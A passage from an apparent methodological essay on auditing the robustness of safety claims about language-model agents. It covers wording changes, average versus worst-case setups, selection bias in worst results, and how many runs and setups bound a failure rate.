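A robustness claim usually covers "small" changes, but researchers disagree about which changes count as small. Ye and colleagues treat a switch from "cooperate" and "defect" to "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" as a change of presentation, because the payoffs stay the same. Bin Tareaf treats a similar switch as a change of design, because the new words add a moral judgment. GPT-5.2's shift of 19 points is a sign of fragility on the first view, but may be a sensible response to new information on the second.

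Counting changed words doesn't show how much a setup has changed, since adding "not" can reverse an instruction. Judging by meaning works better, but even rephrasings with the same facts and options changed the decisions of the policy committees described earlier. Reid and colleagues write that after a change of wording or a new tool, "one is effectively testing a different agent". Taken literally, this would require a new test after every edit.

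For a safety claim, it may be more useful to ask which changes people will make without retesting. If a company lets its staff reformat prompts freely, its claim depends on reformatting being harmless, so the audit should include it. The audit can leave reformatting out if the company locks the prompt and retests after every edit. The audit should also include large changes, such as a provider replacing the underlying model, if the company would keep relying on its old results.

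### The average setup or the worst one

GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 98, 97 and 23 percent of rounds with the three persona formats. The average, 73 percent, is not close to any of these rates. Whether it is still useful depends on who chooses the setup.

If thousands of customers write their own prompts and each failure does limited damage, an average weighted by how often customers use each kind of prompt predicts the total harm. An unweighted average gives a rare kind of prompt as much influence as a common one. If a single failure would be catastrophic, or an attacker can choose the prompt, the result for the worst kind of prompt matters more than the average. A company that uses only one fixed prompt needs the result for that prompt.

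The worst result in an audit is hard to interpret because it is partly due to bad luck. Suppose 20 setups all have a true failure rate of 10 percent and the tester runs each 30 times. The worst observed failure rate will be about 21 percent on average. The tester should therefore run the worst setup again and use only the new runs to estimate its failure rate.

The worst tested setup can also be much safer than the worst possible one. If 1 in 50 setups is dangerous, a random sample of 20 will miss them all about two-thirds of the time. A deliberate search, such as the disruptions that Reid and colleagues recommend, is more likely to find them. But its results can't be used to estimate how common dangerous setups are, so a tester who wants to both find them and estimate how common they are has to keep the random sample and the search separate.

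### Is robustness an impossible standard?

Almost any group of agents will fail under some instruction, such as an order to sabotage one another. If a safety claim had to hold under every possible change to the setup, nobody could make one. Critics can add that all empirical methods are sensitive to choices of setup, and that testing dozens of setups is too expensive for small research groups.

Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have developed routine checks for their own sensitivities, and that simulations with language models need some too. They ask only that a claim hold within its stated scope, so a modest claim needs only a modest audit. The computing required is also less of an obstacle than it may seem, at least with small models. Bin Tareaf did all 9,115 runs on one consumer graphics card.

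A developer who states the scope of a test can choose changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Listing the changes before the test prevents the developer from dropping any that turn out badly, but the developer can still leave risky ones off the list. Having an outside tester pick some of the changes would be a better safeguard.

A result that stays the same across many setups is stronger evidence than one that stays the same across any number of seeds of one setup. For example, one test might consist of a thousand safe runs of one setup, and another of ten safe runs of each of 100 setups drawn at random from those that customers use. The first test limits the failure rate of its one setup to 0.3 percent but sets no limit for the others. The second limits the average failure rate over all the customers' setups to between 0.3 percent, if all setups are equally risky, and 3 percent, if each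 setup either always fails or never does. In the latter case, ten runs of a setup provide no more information than one.

The argument for varying the setup has two limits. A company that will only ever use one setup learns more from a thousand runs of it than from testing 100 different ones. And 100 setups can share a flaw that varying the prompts won't expose, for example if all of them stop after 100 rounds or use a simulated customer who never lies.
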